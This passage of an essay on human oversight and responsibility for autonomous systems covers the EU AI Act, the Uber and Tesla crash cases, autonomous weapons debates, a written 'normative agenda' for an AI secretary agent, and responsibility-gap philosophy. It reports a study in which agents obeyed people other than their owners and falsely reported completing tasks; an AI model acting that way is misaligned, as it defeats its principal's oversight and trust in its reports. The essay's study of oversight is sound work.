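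- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. The law covers reliability, understanding and the ability to act, but sets no general figure for any of them. It is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a police list, where two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

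These duties were originally due to apply to hiring software from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

Article 14's stated purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In Amoroso and Tamburrini's terms, the overseer's role is mainly that of a fail-safe actor. An overseer who meets all the Article's requirements might still not be blameworthy when something goes wrong, and nothing in the Article contradicts this.

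Its weakest requirement is awareness of over-reliance, because people in the résumé experiment followed advice they thought was poor. A company could learn more by testing its overseers. Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to check whether screeners notice them. An employer could likewise insert applications with deliberately wrong rankings and count how many Herbert corrects. Regulators would still have to decide whether a measured rate of, say, seven in ten is enough.

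### Two road deaths in court

In fatal cases, courts have had to decide how much control was enough. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path correctly. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the software was not designed to consider that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk. The test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at a phone. The Board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for assessing risks inadequately and doing too little about driver complacency. Uber had earlier cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

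Only the driver faced criminal charges. In 2019 a prosecutor decided there was no basis for charging Uber, which had settled with members of Herzberg's family. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Vasquez had working brakes, a clear task and the power to stop the car, which is more than the operator with the button and the light had. But the job was to watch a car that usually drove well by itself, and Uber had removed the colleague who might have noticed the phone. On a view that allows degrees of responsibility, this reduces Vasquez's blame without removing it, and some of Uber's managers also deserve blame, though no court decided how much.

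In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided responsibility for a fatal crash between the driver and the manufacturer. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found him 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

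The jury's percentages had to add up to 100 because they divided the compensatory damages, but blame doesn't have to be divided that way. McGee could be fully to blame for taking his eyes off the road, and Tesla's managers could also be fully to blame for selling a system that let him do so. The punitive damages reflect this better than the percentages do, because they are meant to punish Tesla for its own conduct, most of which took place long before McGee dropped his phone.

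## Can instructions given in advance count as control?

McGee could have prevented the Key Largo crash seconds before it happened, and Tesla's managers could have done so long before. People who oversee autonomous systems can often make decisions only in advance, because the system acts too quickly or too often for anyone to approve each action. Writers on autonomous weapons have disagreed for more than a decade about whether deciding in advance is enough for control.

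### Before each attack or before the launch?

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues for a treaty under which nobody may take a life without "an informed and considered human decision" in each use of force. The person deciding must have training, good information and time to deliberate. Someone who hurriedly approves targets from a list would not meet this standard, and Asaro thinks it unethical to design a system that puts people in that position.

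Asaro's main argument is that the laws of war require judgement in each case. For example, civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under guidelines from the International Committee of the Red Cross, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to do enough harm, causes that harm directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. A shopkeeper who shoots at soldiers to stop them from murdering his family is acting in self-defence, so he remains protected. A planner cannot know the day before whether a man with a rifle will be fighting for one side or defending his family. Asaro adds that a machine should only advise, even if it could tell civilians from combatants better than any soldier, because a human has a duty to consider the lives at stake.

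Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, replies that the law governs the effects of an attack and does not require the weapon itself to apply the rules. Every weapon has a point after which nobody can influence its direct effects. For a sniper, this point comes when he or she pulls the trigger. For a cruise missile that operators can reprogram in flight, it comes some time after launch. For a weapon that searches an area for enemy tanks, it comes at launch.

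Before that point, NATO's political council sets goals and approves broad sets of targets. Planners then work through a six-phase cycle in which they analyse the commander's goals, select and check targets, compare weapons, assign them, plan and carry out the attack, and assess the results. Whoever authorises the launch must consider the weapon, the situation, how the situation might change before the weapon strikes, and how accurate the intelligence is. If they aren't convinced that the effects will be lawful, they must cancel or postpone the launch, or set tighter limits, such as a smaller area, a shorter search or only targets that don't look like anything civilian nearby.

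Suppose a tank-hunting weapon will search a stretch of desert, and the nearest civilians are in a convoy 30 kilometres away, travelling at 40 kilometres an hour. They need 45 minutes to reach the area, so a half-hour search cannot endanger them, but a nine-hour search could. Limiting the search time protects them much as a separate lane protects cyclists from an automated car, but it does not protect a tank crew that tries to surrender twenty minutes after launch.

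Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) consider this approach too permissive. They find it largely unhelpful for targets of opportunity and deeply problematic where civilians are present. NATO procedure normally requires more information and a further approval before anyone attacks a target that planners have not studied individually. A weapon that searches for any tank has to rely on its sensors in place of that step.

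Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with critics such as Asaro that the robotic weapons of 2018 could not follow the reasoning the law requires, so a weapon that started attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment would be outside meaningful human control. But they also agree with Roorda that a person can be in control without being close to the effects in time or space. They object that Roorda seems to assume existing procedures will be enough for any future weapon, even though Saxon's list suggests that commanders may be unable to assess everything a procedure requires.

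Roorda recognises part of this problem, and expects that commanders may restrict a sophisticated weapon more tightly because they cannot predict what it will do. That is sensible, but it depends on commanders knowing how little they understand the weapon. Commanders who overestimate it would see no need for tighter restrictions.

How early a person gives an instruction matters less for control than what they can know when they give it. An officer who spends a day studying an empty stretch of sea may have more control over a later attack there than an operator who presses a button when a light goes on.

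### Advance control directives

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a way to give commanders this knowledge. A commander would sign an "advance control directive" before sending out a system that will act when nobody can intervene, much as patients write advance care directives to state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. This control directive would describe the system, the conditions and missions it is authorised for, the legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for which functions, and what records the system must keep.

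To write the directive, the commander would work through simulations with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They would slow the simulation down for a system that acts too fast to follow, such as an automatic defence against cyberattacks, and speed it up for one that would bore its overseers, such as a vessel on a long undersea patrol. The directive would also have to cover inaction. Suppose an autonomous vessel passes a stranded boat and could help, but doing so would reveal its position. A human captain could decide on the spot, but the commander must decide beforehand whether the vessel should help.

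The medical precedent is discouraging. Devitt acknowledges much evidence that advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Choices near the end of life change rapidly with the patient's condition, and they are very hard to discuss in enough depth beforehand. Devitt replies that militaries can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that the machine will not change its mind about the agreement. But circumstances can still change. A doctor at the bedside can notice that a directive no longer fits, whereas a machine might carry it out in a situation where a person would have stopped.

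Directives are therefore most convincing for narrow tasks, such as robots searching tunnels for trapped miners, one of Devitt's less controversial examples. Devitt argues only that any justified autonomous weapon ought to have a directive, not that any particular weapon is justified.

Being able to recall a weapon would help when something unexpected happens. Devitt notes that the Red Cross has called for effective supervision of autonomous weapons, with timely intervention and deactivation, and the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) again urged states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Recalling the weapon could save the surrendering tank crew, but only if the operator can see them and still communicate with the weapon, and directives are meant for times when nobody can do that.

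### The secretary agent

AI agents usually do less harm with each action, but they perform many more actions. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that handles dozens of items an hour for the head of a research group. If it handled 40 and she took a minute to check each, she would spend 40 minutes of every hour checking and might as well answer the mail herself.

She could look at weekly totals instead. These invented figures show what she might miss:

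| Meeting requests from | Received | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborators and journalists | 60 | 12 (20%) |
| Students | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| **Everyone** | **70** | **20 (29%)** |

Each refusal is defensible because the time was already taken, but students tend to ask at short notice, after collaborators and journalists have booked. The overall figure of 29 per cent looks unremarkable. Even if she thinks to count students separately on Friday, they have already lost a week's supervision. Baum and colleagues describe a similar pattern, in which the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript half a dozen times, each time for a good reason, until the confidential work circulates far more widely than she would allow.

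Baum and colleagues' solution draws on research into how people supervise automated machinery. As the machine does more, the supervisor's work shifts from watching it to planning and instructing beforehand and learning afterwards. Managers who delegate to people work similarly. But an employee picks up much of what matters from training and colleagues, and the manager can ask whether the employee understands. An agent's answer would be weak evidence of how it will behave. Baum and colleagues conclude that the principal has to make her more distal reasons explicit before the agent starts work.

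### The written agenda

They call the resulting document a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content:

- purposes, which specify what the agent should pursue and what takes priority in a conflict
- limits of authority, such as which tools and information it may use and whom it may contact
- considerations to weigh when the rules do not settle a case, such as her duty to her students
- triggers for handing a decision back to her, such as high stakes, an unfamiliar request or a worrying pattern across many decisions

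The triggers mean that she can still intervene while the agent is working, on terms she has set in advance.

The agenda also requires three things of the technology. First, she must be able to express the agenda as reasons, which can have exceptions and outweigh one another. For example, the agent may normally decline unsolicited requests from the media, but not when the journalist is a long-standing collaborator. A closed list of rules would lose this structure. Second, she must be able to inspect what the agent did and compare it with the agenda, across many actions as well as one at a time, because nobody has time to read a separate justification for every action. Third, she must be able to revise a single reason and have the change take effect reliably before the next inspection, without retraining the whole system.

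For the document to give people control over the agent, developers have to train the agent to respond to it, build limits into the agent's software, and add outside safeguards, such as monitors that stop the agent or call in a human.

### One turn of the cycle

The principal specifies the agenda, lets the agent run, inspects the results and revises the agenda. Suppose her first version instructs the agent to keep existing appointments and decline anything that clashes with them. After the bad week, she groups the refusals by who was asking and realises that she never wrote down how much supervision matters to her. She adds a consideration and a trigger:

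- Supervision outweighs a routine meeting with a collaborator or journalist, because students often cannot ask far in advance.
- If the agent has declined two student requests in a week, it must ask her before declining a third.

Before using the new version, she runs it on last week's requests in a test copy of her calendar. She then changes only the sender of a request, from a student to a journalist. If the agent treats both requests the same way, the revision has not taken effect.

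The following week, the agent moves several routine meetings to make room for students. It declines two student requests and refers a third to her because the requested time is on the day a funder expects a report, and the agenda doesn't settle that conflict. She sees the student and finishes the report that evening, but she still has to choose between writing a general rule and continuing to decide such cases herself. A collaborator also complains that the agent has moved the same meeting three times, which she can consider at the next inspection.

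With the trigger, she hears about the pattern after two refusals instead of eight, which does much to solve the problem of finding out too late. But she knew to add it only because a week had gone wrong. Baum and colleagues suggest testing drafts in simulation, which might have revealed the problem earlier. Learning from a bad week is tolerable with a secretary agent, because the principal can apologise to her students and see them on Monday. A commander cannot use a weapon's first mission to discover what the directive left out. Success with office agents would therefore be weak evidence that the same method is good enough for weapons.

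### Where the cycle can fail

Baum and colleagues identify four kinds of failure and who must answer for each. The examples here extend their case:

| Failure | Example | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | She never writes down that supervision matters | The principal |
| Translation | The software reduces "students" to university addresses and misses a student who uses a private one | The provider |
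| Compliance | The agent has the right instruction but sends a manuscript to a persistent stranger | The provider |
| Inspection | She doesn't read the records, or the system's records are unreadable | The principal if she doesn't read them, the provider if she can't |

Harm may also occur when none of these things has gone wrong. Baum and colleagues hold that she still owes an explanation in that case, though she may not deserve blame.

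Agents' failures to comply with instructions are already well documented. Baum and colleagues cite *Agents of Chaos* (2026), in which Shapira and colleagues deliberately tried to make working agents misbehave and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and some reported completing tasks they had not completed. False reports are especially damaging because a principal who relies on them could inspect conscientiously every week and be misled every time. She would do better to check the calendar and the mail server directly.

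Baum and colleagues say the evidence suggests that current systems do not meet their three demands in any substantial sense. They argue that if high-risk agents need this kind of oversight, organisations should postpone using them until the technology improves. This is reasonable for high-risk uses, but few research groups will wait that long to use agents for low-risk tasks such as arranging meetings.

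### Paperwork and workload

An organisation could write an agenda, schedule inspections and file the revisions without changing anything the agent does. Baum and colleagues accept that their proposal could produce this illusion of control, and claim only that their demands make the illusion easier to recognise. A regulator could test for it by changing one consideration and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes. If an agenda hasn't changed after a year of monthly inspections, it may be very good, but more likely nobody is reading the records.

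Reading them is a lot of work, and Baum and colleagues expect that a principal without support will fail even if the technology is sound. The agent handles 40 items an hour, or 1,600 in a 40-hour week. If she read 50 of them at random, she would have only about a 22 per cent chance of seeing any of the eight declined student requests, and if she saw one, the refusal would look reasonable. Software that groups similar decisions would help, but someone has to know which groups to compare.

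The students would probably notice first. Giving them an easy way to complain might do more good than another hour of reading, as long as the complaints don't go through the agent that sorts her mail.

Her employer or funder may also dictate parts of the agenda. She could then have to answer for limits she did not choose, such as a data policy that stops the agent from recognising which requests come from students.

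### Other proposals for overseeing agents

Baum and colleagues describe several other recent proposals in which people set limits before an agent acts. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) call this arrangement "human-over-the-loop". Researchers from a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany recommend work on guardrails that developers would set before deployment. According to Baum and colleagues, these proposals specify the human's position but not which reasons the agent must track or on whose authority.

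Li, Feng and Sun (2026) focus more on control while the system is running, including the ability to interrupt, override and audit it. This would help if the secretary agent started sending manuscripts to strangers, but it would help less with the declined meetings, because none of them would give the principal a reason to interrupt.

GRACE, a design by Jahn and colleagues (2026), has three components. One determines which types of action are permissible, another chooses the most useful of these, and a guard enforces the limits. The guard could block a forbidden email even if someone had persuaded the rest of the system to send it. But declining a meeting is usually permissible, so the guard would protect the students only if the limits also covered patterns of refusals. GRACE is better suited to enforcing part of an agenda than to replacing it.

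### More than one principal

The account by Baum and colleagues covers only a single human principal, and it also leaves aside agents that negotiate with one another. Even the secretary agent could soon fall outside these limits if the students had agents too. A student's agent and the supervisor's could then move the same meeting back and forth all week, even though each followed its own agenda perfectly.

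Most weapons fall outside them as well, since a political council, a commander, legal advisers and the attacking unit all contribute to the instructions. But NATO's procedure shows how several layers of instructions can fit together. As Roorda describes it, the commander needs the council's approval to add targets, but can impose stricter limits on a unit without asking. A company could adopt the same rule for its AI agents, letting managers tighten the company's agenda but not loosen it.

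This would keep the instructions consistent, but the people behind them might each understand only part of the system. Devitt would require the commander who signs a directive to know the system intimately, while more senior officers could rely on a summary. Even then, the signature means little unless the commander is also free to refuse.

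## Can someone be responsible without having had this control?

Even if the head of the research group writes a good agenda, tests it and reads her agent's records every Friday, the agent may still leak a colleague's work. Suppose Samir, a collaborator, sends her an unpublished draft. Her instructions forbid the agent to share unpublished work, and she has tested the ban with emails and shared files. When the agent books a room for a meeting about the draft, it types the draft's main finding into a box marked "topic". The booking system shows topics on a public web page, where a rival group reads the finding and publishes it first. Suppose also that neither she nor the company that provides the agent was careless, and that nobody could reasonably have foreseen a leak through a room booking.

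If responsibility requires control and knowledge, nobody seems to be responsible for this leak. Several philosophers reject that conclusion or think it matters less than it appears to.

### Was there ever a gap?

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) accept that some killers are too independent for anyone else to be responsible for them and too immature to be responsible themselves. Their example is the murder of the toddler James Bulger by two ten-year-old boys in 1993. If the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen it, no one was fully responsible. But Simpson and Müller deny that the same is true of child soldiers, to whom Sparrow compared autonomous weapons. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, and Kony is responsible for the killings they carried out.

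Their general point is that it is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who is not competent to do it, even if that person is nearly competent. If a learner crashes while driving alone, the person who handed over the keys is responsible. By the same reasoning, the commanders and politicians who deploy a nearly autonomous weapon are responsible for its unjust killings.

The comparison with the learner works less well once the learner passes the test. From then on the new driver is responsible, and whoever lends them a car usually isn't. A machine can also pass its tests, but that doesn't make it responsible for anything. If its owner is no longer negligent in using it, we need another reason to hold the owner responsible.

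Simpson and Müller partly allow for this, since they accept that some failures are nobody's fault if society has set its tolerance for failure properly. Suppose a malaria drug is within tolerance if it makes no more than one patient in 1,000 hallucinate. If the drug meets that limit and a patient hallucinates, nobody is to blame, but the company is responsible because it knowingly sells a drug that can cause serious harm. They call this a blameworthiness gap and accept that autonomous weapons create one.

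On this view, the provider of the secretary agent is responsible for the leak if it knew that its product would sometimes disclose confidential material. Whether anyone is to blame depends on how often such agents leak, which we can't tell from a single case. If a university has a thousand agents that each handle 1,600 items a week, or about 80,000 a year, it should expect 800 leaks a year at a rate of one in 100,000 items, and eight at a rate of one in 10 million.

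Others deny the gap more completely. Veluwenkamp counts Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer among them, who argued in 2017 that our everyday ideas about responsibility are robust enough to handle new technology. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) rejects both the pessimists who would stop using AI and the optimists who look for ways to bridge the gap. Tigard sees moral responsibility as a practice flexible enough to adapt to new kinds of machine.

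People have adapted their ideas of responsibility before, for example to hold companies responsible as well as individuals. But Samir can't work out from that flexibility alone whom to hold responsible when each obvious candidate took care. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also object to treating the gap as a false problem. They distinguish four kinds of gap, and closing one may leave another open. Even if Samir finds someone to blame, that person may be unable to explain what happened.

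### Supervisors and commanders

In work from 2018 that Veluwenkamp summarises, Sven Nyholm proposes thinking of people as the supervisors of autonomous systems and drawing on philosophical accounts of how agents act together. A ship's captain, to take a familiar example, may be responsible for a collision that happened while he was asleep, because he trained the officer on watch, wrote the standing orders and could have asked to be woken in fog.

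Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that the case for a responsibility gap is based on the mistaken assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. A commander may not choose the target, but she can partly control whether anyone dies by deciding whether and where to send the weapon. He thinks this supports the more general idea that superiors can be responsible because they are in command.

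The head of the research group was in command in this sense. She chose to use the agent, wrote its instructions and could have denied it access to Samir's draft. If that is enough control, she is responsible for the leak even though she had no part in booking the room.

However, ordinary command divides responsibility between two people. Sparrow's commander is responsible for what happens when subordinates obey her orders, but not for what they do when they defy them. International criminal law likewise holds commanders responsible for their troops' crimes only under certain conditions, such as when the commanders knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps. We can blame a soldier who ignores an order that the commander had every reason to expect him to follow, but we can't blame an AI agent that ignores a ban on sharing drafts.

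A defender of command responsibility could reply that the commander should then bear all the responsibility, because she chose a subordinate that cannot bear any. This seems fair if she chose freely and knew what she was choosing. It is less fair if her employer required her to use the agent, or if she is a supervisor in name only. Even a supervisor with real power may have taken a reasonable risk. To decide whether the head of the group was wrong to give her agent the draft, we have to ask how risky doing so was.

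### Is the risk acceptable?

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* that there are no responsibility gaps. Some harms are accidents for which nobody deserves blame. For the others, designers, engineers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame, much as a drunk driver is to blame for his earlier decision to drink.

In their later paper, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that the very concept of a responsibility gap contradicts itself:

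1. In a responsibility gap, blame is fitting but it is impossible to blame anyone.
2. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
3. If there is a reason to do something, it is possible to do it.
4. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone, which contradicts the first step.

The third step is doubtful. If a stranger pulls your child out of a river and disappears, you seem to have a reason to thank them even if you can never find them. People who believe in responsibility gaps can also avoid the contradiction by rejecting the first step. They only need to claim that someone ought to be in a position to take responsibility for serious harms, and that something is wrong with an arrangement that prevents this.

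Another of Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's arguments is more persuasive. It responds to Sparrow's observation that a human pilot who bombed the surrendering soldiers could be tried as a war criminal. They call this kind of comparison between a machine and a human the anthropomorphic mistake. A machine that cannot respond to moral reasons is more like a young child than a pilot, and when a three-year-old repeats a secret, we don't conclude that there is a gap in responsibility.

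Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think we should worry about control gaps instead. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio used this term for cases where people lack control they ought to have, but Veluwenkamp and Hindriks apply it to the machine itself. A machine has a control gap if its control over what it does falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. The people who design, build and regulate the machine have a duty to close the gap.

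A control gap exists when a machine exposes others to an unacceptable risk. This can happen before anyone is hurt, just as a drunk driver exposes others to such a risk even if he gets home safely. A sober driver who hits someone because the sun dazzled her may have exposed others only to an acceptable risk, even if the result is terrible. Critics took Veluwenkamp and Hindriks to mean that a machine is acceptable if it makes fewer mistakes than people do. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that the standard for machines may be higher, because we forgive some human weaknesses that a machine need not have.

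On this view, Samir's leak raises the practical question of whether the agent leaks too often, or rarely enough that this was an accident. If it leaks too often, the provider could block text from confidential files wherever the agent tries to enter it, the university could keep agents out of systems with public pages, or the head of the group could review anything that draws on a draft before approving it.

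This approach is the most useful for preventing the next leak, but it needs an independent standard of acceptable risk. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks explain acceptable risk partly by pointing to accidents for which nobody is to blame, so using it to decide who is to blame would be circular. They also write that a machine's control gap will result from a failure by the people behind it, but they accept that ignorance can be an excuse. An agent might leak ten times more often than is acceptable because of a flaw that no reasonable test would have revealed, and then nobody would be to blame for the harm to the victim.

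Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could accept this, since on their view blame would not be fitting. Samir would still want to know what happened to his work, and it is not obvious from their account who has to tell him.

### Owing an answer without being at fault

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that many people may have to tell him. Kiener proposes that a person is morally answerable for a harm if two things are true:

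- They caused the harm or contributed to causing it.
- They already had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm.

Neither condition requires fault, so Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. His main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver caused the death, and all drivers have an obligation to guard against hitting people. Kiener concludes that the child's parents may demand an answer from him. The driver should explain what happened and how he took care, and acknowledge his part in the death. The answer can be short if it's already clear that he did nothing wrong.

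This resembles strict liability in law, under which a court can convict people or make them pay without proof of fault. But evidence that someone took care makes no difference in strict liability, whereas in Kiener's account it is a large part of the answer and can show that blame would be undeserved.

Kiener's argument builds on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you had a reason to take your children to the beach today but didn't, that reason still gives you a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. The lorry driver did everything he should have done to avoid hitting anyone, but a child died. If he shrugged and told the parents that it was bad luck and nothing to do with him, he would be treating them with contempt. Kiener thinks the best explanation for this is that the driver owes them an answer, though he does not consider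 the argument conclusive.

The parents have a right to demand an account of the driver's conduct, but not of the conduct of a passer-by who saw the accident. Kiener can explain this difference. One could object that the driver should speak to the parents out of ordinary decency, without owing them anything, but decency also gives the passer-by a reason to comfort them, so it doesn't explain why they can demand an account only from the driver.

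Baum and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents. The head of the research group has a duty to protect her collaborators' confidential work, and she contributed to the leak by giving the agent access to the draft. She therefore owes Samir an answer, even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent typed the finding into that box. She might give him a justification by showing that her instructions and checks were as good as her role required. If they were not, she might still have an excuse, such as ignorance she could not reasonably have avoided. If she can offer neither, she may deserve blame. The provider also owes an answer, because its agent failed to follow a clear instruction, but she still owes hers.

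### Shoemaker's objection

Shoemaker, who distinguished answerability from other kinds of responsibility, would not accept that she is answerable for the leak. He holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. A harm reflects a person's judgement if they still endorse their reason for acting, or if it makes sense for them to change how they make such decisions in future. The lorry driver had no reason to hit a child, and he ought not to change anything about his driving as a result.

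Shoemaker adds that people can be answerable only if they had access to the reasons against what they did. Access requires both the ability to respond to those reasons and an opportunity to do so in the situation. The head of the group had the ability to protect Samir's draft but no opportunity, because she didn't know the agent was filling in the booking form and had no cause to suspect that the form was public.

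Baum and colleagues, following Kiener, reply that answerability does require an opportunity, but that the opportunity can come earlier. The main reason against the leak was that it would harm Samir. She responded to this reason when she banned the agent from sharing drafts and tested the ban. She could do this without foreseeing a leak through a room booking, because she knew that confidential work can leak somehow.

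Such a general expectation seemed too weak to justify blaming car manufacturers for any fatal crash. It is more plausible as a basis for demanding an answer, since having to answer is a much smaller burden on a careful person than undeserved blame.

The reply clearly shows that she is answerable for her precautions, but less clearly that she is answerable for the leak. Suppose a colleague uses the same agent with the same instructions in a building where the booking system is private, so nothing leaks. Both had the same opportunity to take precautions, so that opportunity can't explain why only she owes anyone an answer for a leak. Kiener's first condition explains it, because only she contributed to a leak, but that was a matter of luck. Baum and colleagues accept that luck affects any role, and hold that it need not lead to blame.

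Shoemaker could agree that she should talk to Samir and still deny that the leak reflects anything about her judgement. To some extent, then, he and Kiener use "answerable" differently. Shoemaker is asking what a harm reveals about a person, while Kiener is asking what that person owes the victim. Kiener's sense is more useful to Samir, because he needs someone to question before he can find out whether anyone used poor judgement.

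### Too many people to ask

Kiener's conditions apply to many people. In one of his examples, Carol writes software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused a crash, but together they do. Carol and Dan both owe the victims an answer. Testers, regulators, interface designers and safety consultants may owe one too, if they contributed to the crash and had a duty to guard against crashes.

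Kiener therefore thinks that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, not a gap. He admits that this is also a problem, because it isn't feasible to hold everyone answerable, and it would be arbitrary and unjust to single out a few. He suggests that those who contributed more may have a stronger obligation to answer, and that it may be appropriate to approach them first.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could voluntarily accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever a military robot does. The obvious objection is that nobody can become responsible just by declaring it. Kiener replies in part that the volunteer may already have owed an answer, and that by coming forward they let victims turn to them without singling anyone out unfairly. This reply works for a general who approved the weapon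 and could have stopped its use, but not for an officer with no connection to the weapon who signs because someone had to.

Samir should start with the head of the research group, because he entrusted the draft to her. She is also better placed than he is to get an answer from the provider, since she is its customer.

### Is an answer enough?

Many people who worry about responsibility gaps want someone to be blameworthy. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes the worry about military robots as a worry that there is nobody to punish. Kiener replies that it is unclear what blame would add once people have a fair and workable way of holding one another answerable. He does not rule out blame, since an inquiry may reveal that someone was at fault, but he thinks we should not look for it before the inquiry gives us grounds.

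For Samir, a good answer may well be enough, especially with a public statement that the finding was his. If nobody did anything wrong, blaming someone would add an injustice. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), by the philosopher John Danaher, goes further and argues that we should sometimes welcome responsibility gaps. Some moral choices involve a loss whatever we do, and leaving them to a machine could spare people the burden of making them.

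But Samir needs to be able to check the answer. A provider could send everyone the same letter, expressing regret for the incident and describing its rigorous tests. Unless Samir or someone acting for him can see the agent's records and the test results, he can't tell a faultless accident from a careless one. Strict answerability would then protect careless companies, which could admit that they owe an answer and give a false one.

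An answer seems less likely to be enough for the families of the soldiers who were bombed while surrendering. Suppose the officer who launched the aircraft tells them truthfully that it had passed every test and that she had no reason to expect it to do this. Sparrow wanted someone who could justly be held responsible, and an explanation from an officer who deserves no punishment would probably not satisfy him.

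Kiener's challenge still has some force here, because convicting a blameless officer would be unjust, however much the families wanted it. But Sparrow wanted armies to avoid using such weapons, not to convict blameless officers. If an army expects its weapons to kill surrendering soldiers now and then, and expects to have only a faultless officer's explanation to offer the families, it has a reason not to launch them. For a secretary agent that occasionally leaks a draft, the prospect of having to apologise is a reason to be careful, but seldom a reason to do without the agent.

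## Do people in different cultures assign control and responsibility differently?

Whether a faultless officer's explanation would satisfy the soldiers' families may depend partly on where they live. In 1996 Japan's health minister apologised publicly and accepted a 20 per cent pay cut because the ministry's negligence had led to HIV-contaminated blood products and the deaths of hundreds of haemophiliacs. The minister had joined the ministry long after the harm was done. When a Japan Air Lines jet crashed in 1985, killing more than 500 people, the airline's head apologised and resigned before anyone had identified the cause. He also travelled the country to apologise to the victims' families, according to Columbia Business School.

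The Japanese public may have blamed these leaders, thought they had some control over what happened, or just expected the person at the top to answer for the organisation. Researchers often ask only who is "responsible", which can mean any of these, so it matters what each study measured.

### Blaming a leader who arrived afterwards

Zemba, Young and Morris (2006), in *Blaming leaders for organizational accidents*, designed a story that separates blame from control. A pupil gets food poisoning because the school cook forgot to put the eggs in the refrigerator. In one version, the principal took over only after the incident. In the other, the principal had already run the school for five years. The readers were 56 students at Stanford University in the United States and 60 at Gakushuin University in Japan, who rated how responsible each party was from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest):

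| Who is responsible? | American students | Japanese students |
|---|---|---|
| Cook* | 3.94 | 3.87 |
| School* | 2.94 | 3.84 |
| Former principal* | 2.32 | 3.13 |
| Principal who arrived afterwards | 1.29 | 2.16 |
| Principal in charge at the time | 2.17 | 3.00 |

*In the version with a new principal.

The Japanese students blamed the new principal more and were more willing to cut the principal's pay, but they did not think the new principal could have prevented the poisoning. The researchers had asked the students about this and excluded the only two who thought the principal could have prevented it, both American.

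Zemba and colleagues explain this as "proxy logic", in which people first blame the organisation, then extend the blame to whoever currently represents it, since nobody can jail or humiliate a school. In support of this explanation, students who blamed the school tended to blame the new principal too, especially if they saw the principal as representing the school.

Control still mattered in both countries. The Americans rated the principal 0.88 points higher when the principal had been in charge at the time, and the Japanese 0.84 points higher. These effects were about as large as the difference between the countries. Both groups put most of the responsibility on the cook. The Japanese students also disagreed among themselves about the new principal. Their ratings had a standard deviation of 1.04 points, larger than the 0.87-point difference between the two national averages, and some of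 them must have given the lowest possible rating.

Another of the stories shows that Americans do not always require control either. Two factories by a lake release wastes that are harmless separately but form a poison when they mix, which even the most advanced science could not have predicted. When both factories had always belonged to one company, 27 American students rated its heads' responsibility at 7.22 on a scale from 0 to 10, and 27 Japanese students rated it at 8.22. When two separate companies had released the waste and then merged, the American rating was 4.96 and the Japanese rating 8.41, although the same people had run the factories throughout.

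In the American sample, Asian Americans' answers were closer to the Japanese pattern than European Americans' were. Zemba and colleagues take this as evidence that the difference comes from culture and not just from each country's laws. But only about 25 Asian Americans took part, roughly eight per version of the story.

Students may also not represent their whole country. In *Corporate Crime through Citizens' Eyes*, Hamilton and Sanders report surveys from 1993 in which about 600 people in each of Washington, Tokyo and Moscow judged wrongdoing in organisations. How people assigned responsibility was more strongly related to their education than to their social class, so two groups of university students may differ from their fellow citizens in ways that affect the comparison.

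### Who should apologise?

Zemba and colleagues asked about apology separately in a postal survey of 325 adults in Kashiwa, a city near Tokyo. In the survey's scenario, a shipping company employee injures someone while speeding, and a new manager takes over just afterwards. Respondents rated the new manager's responsibility at 2.06 out of 4 when the employee had been driving for work, and at about 1.5 when he had been driving on a holiday.

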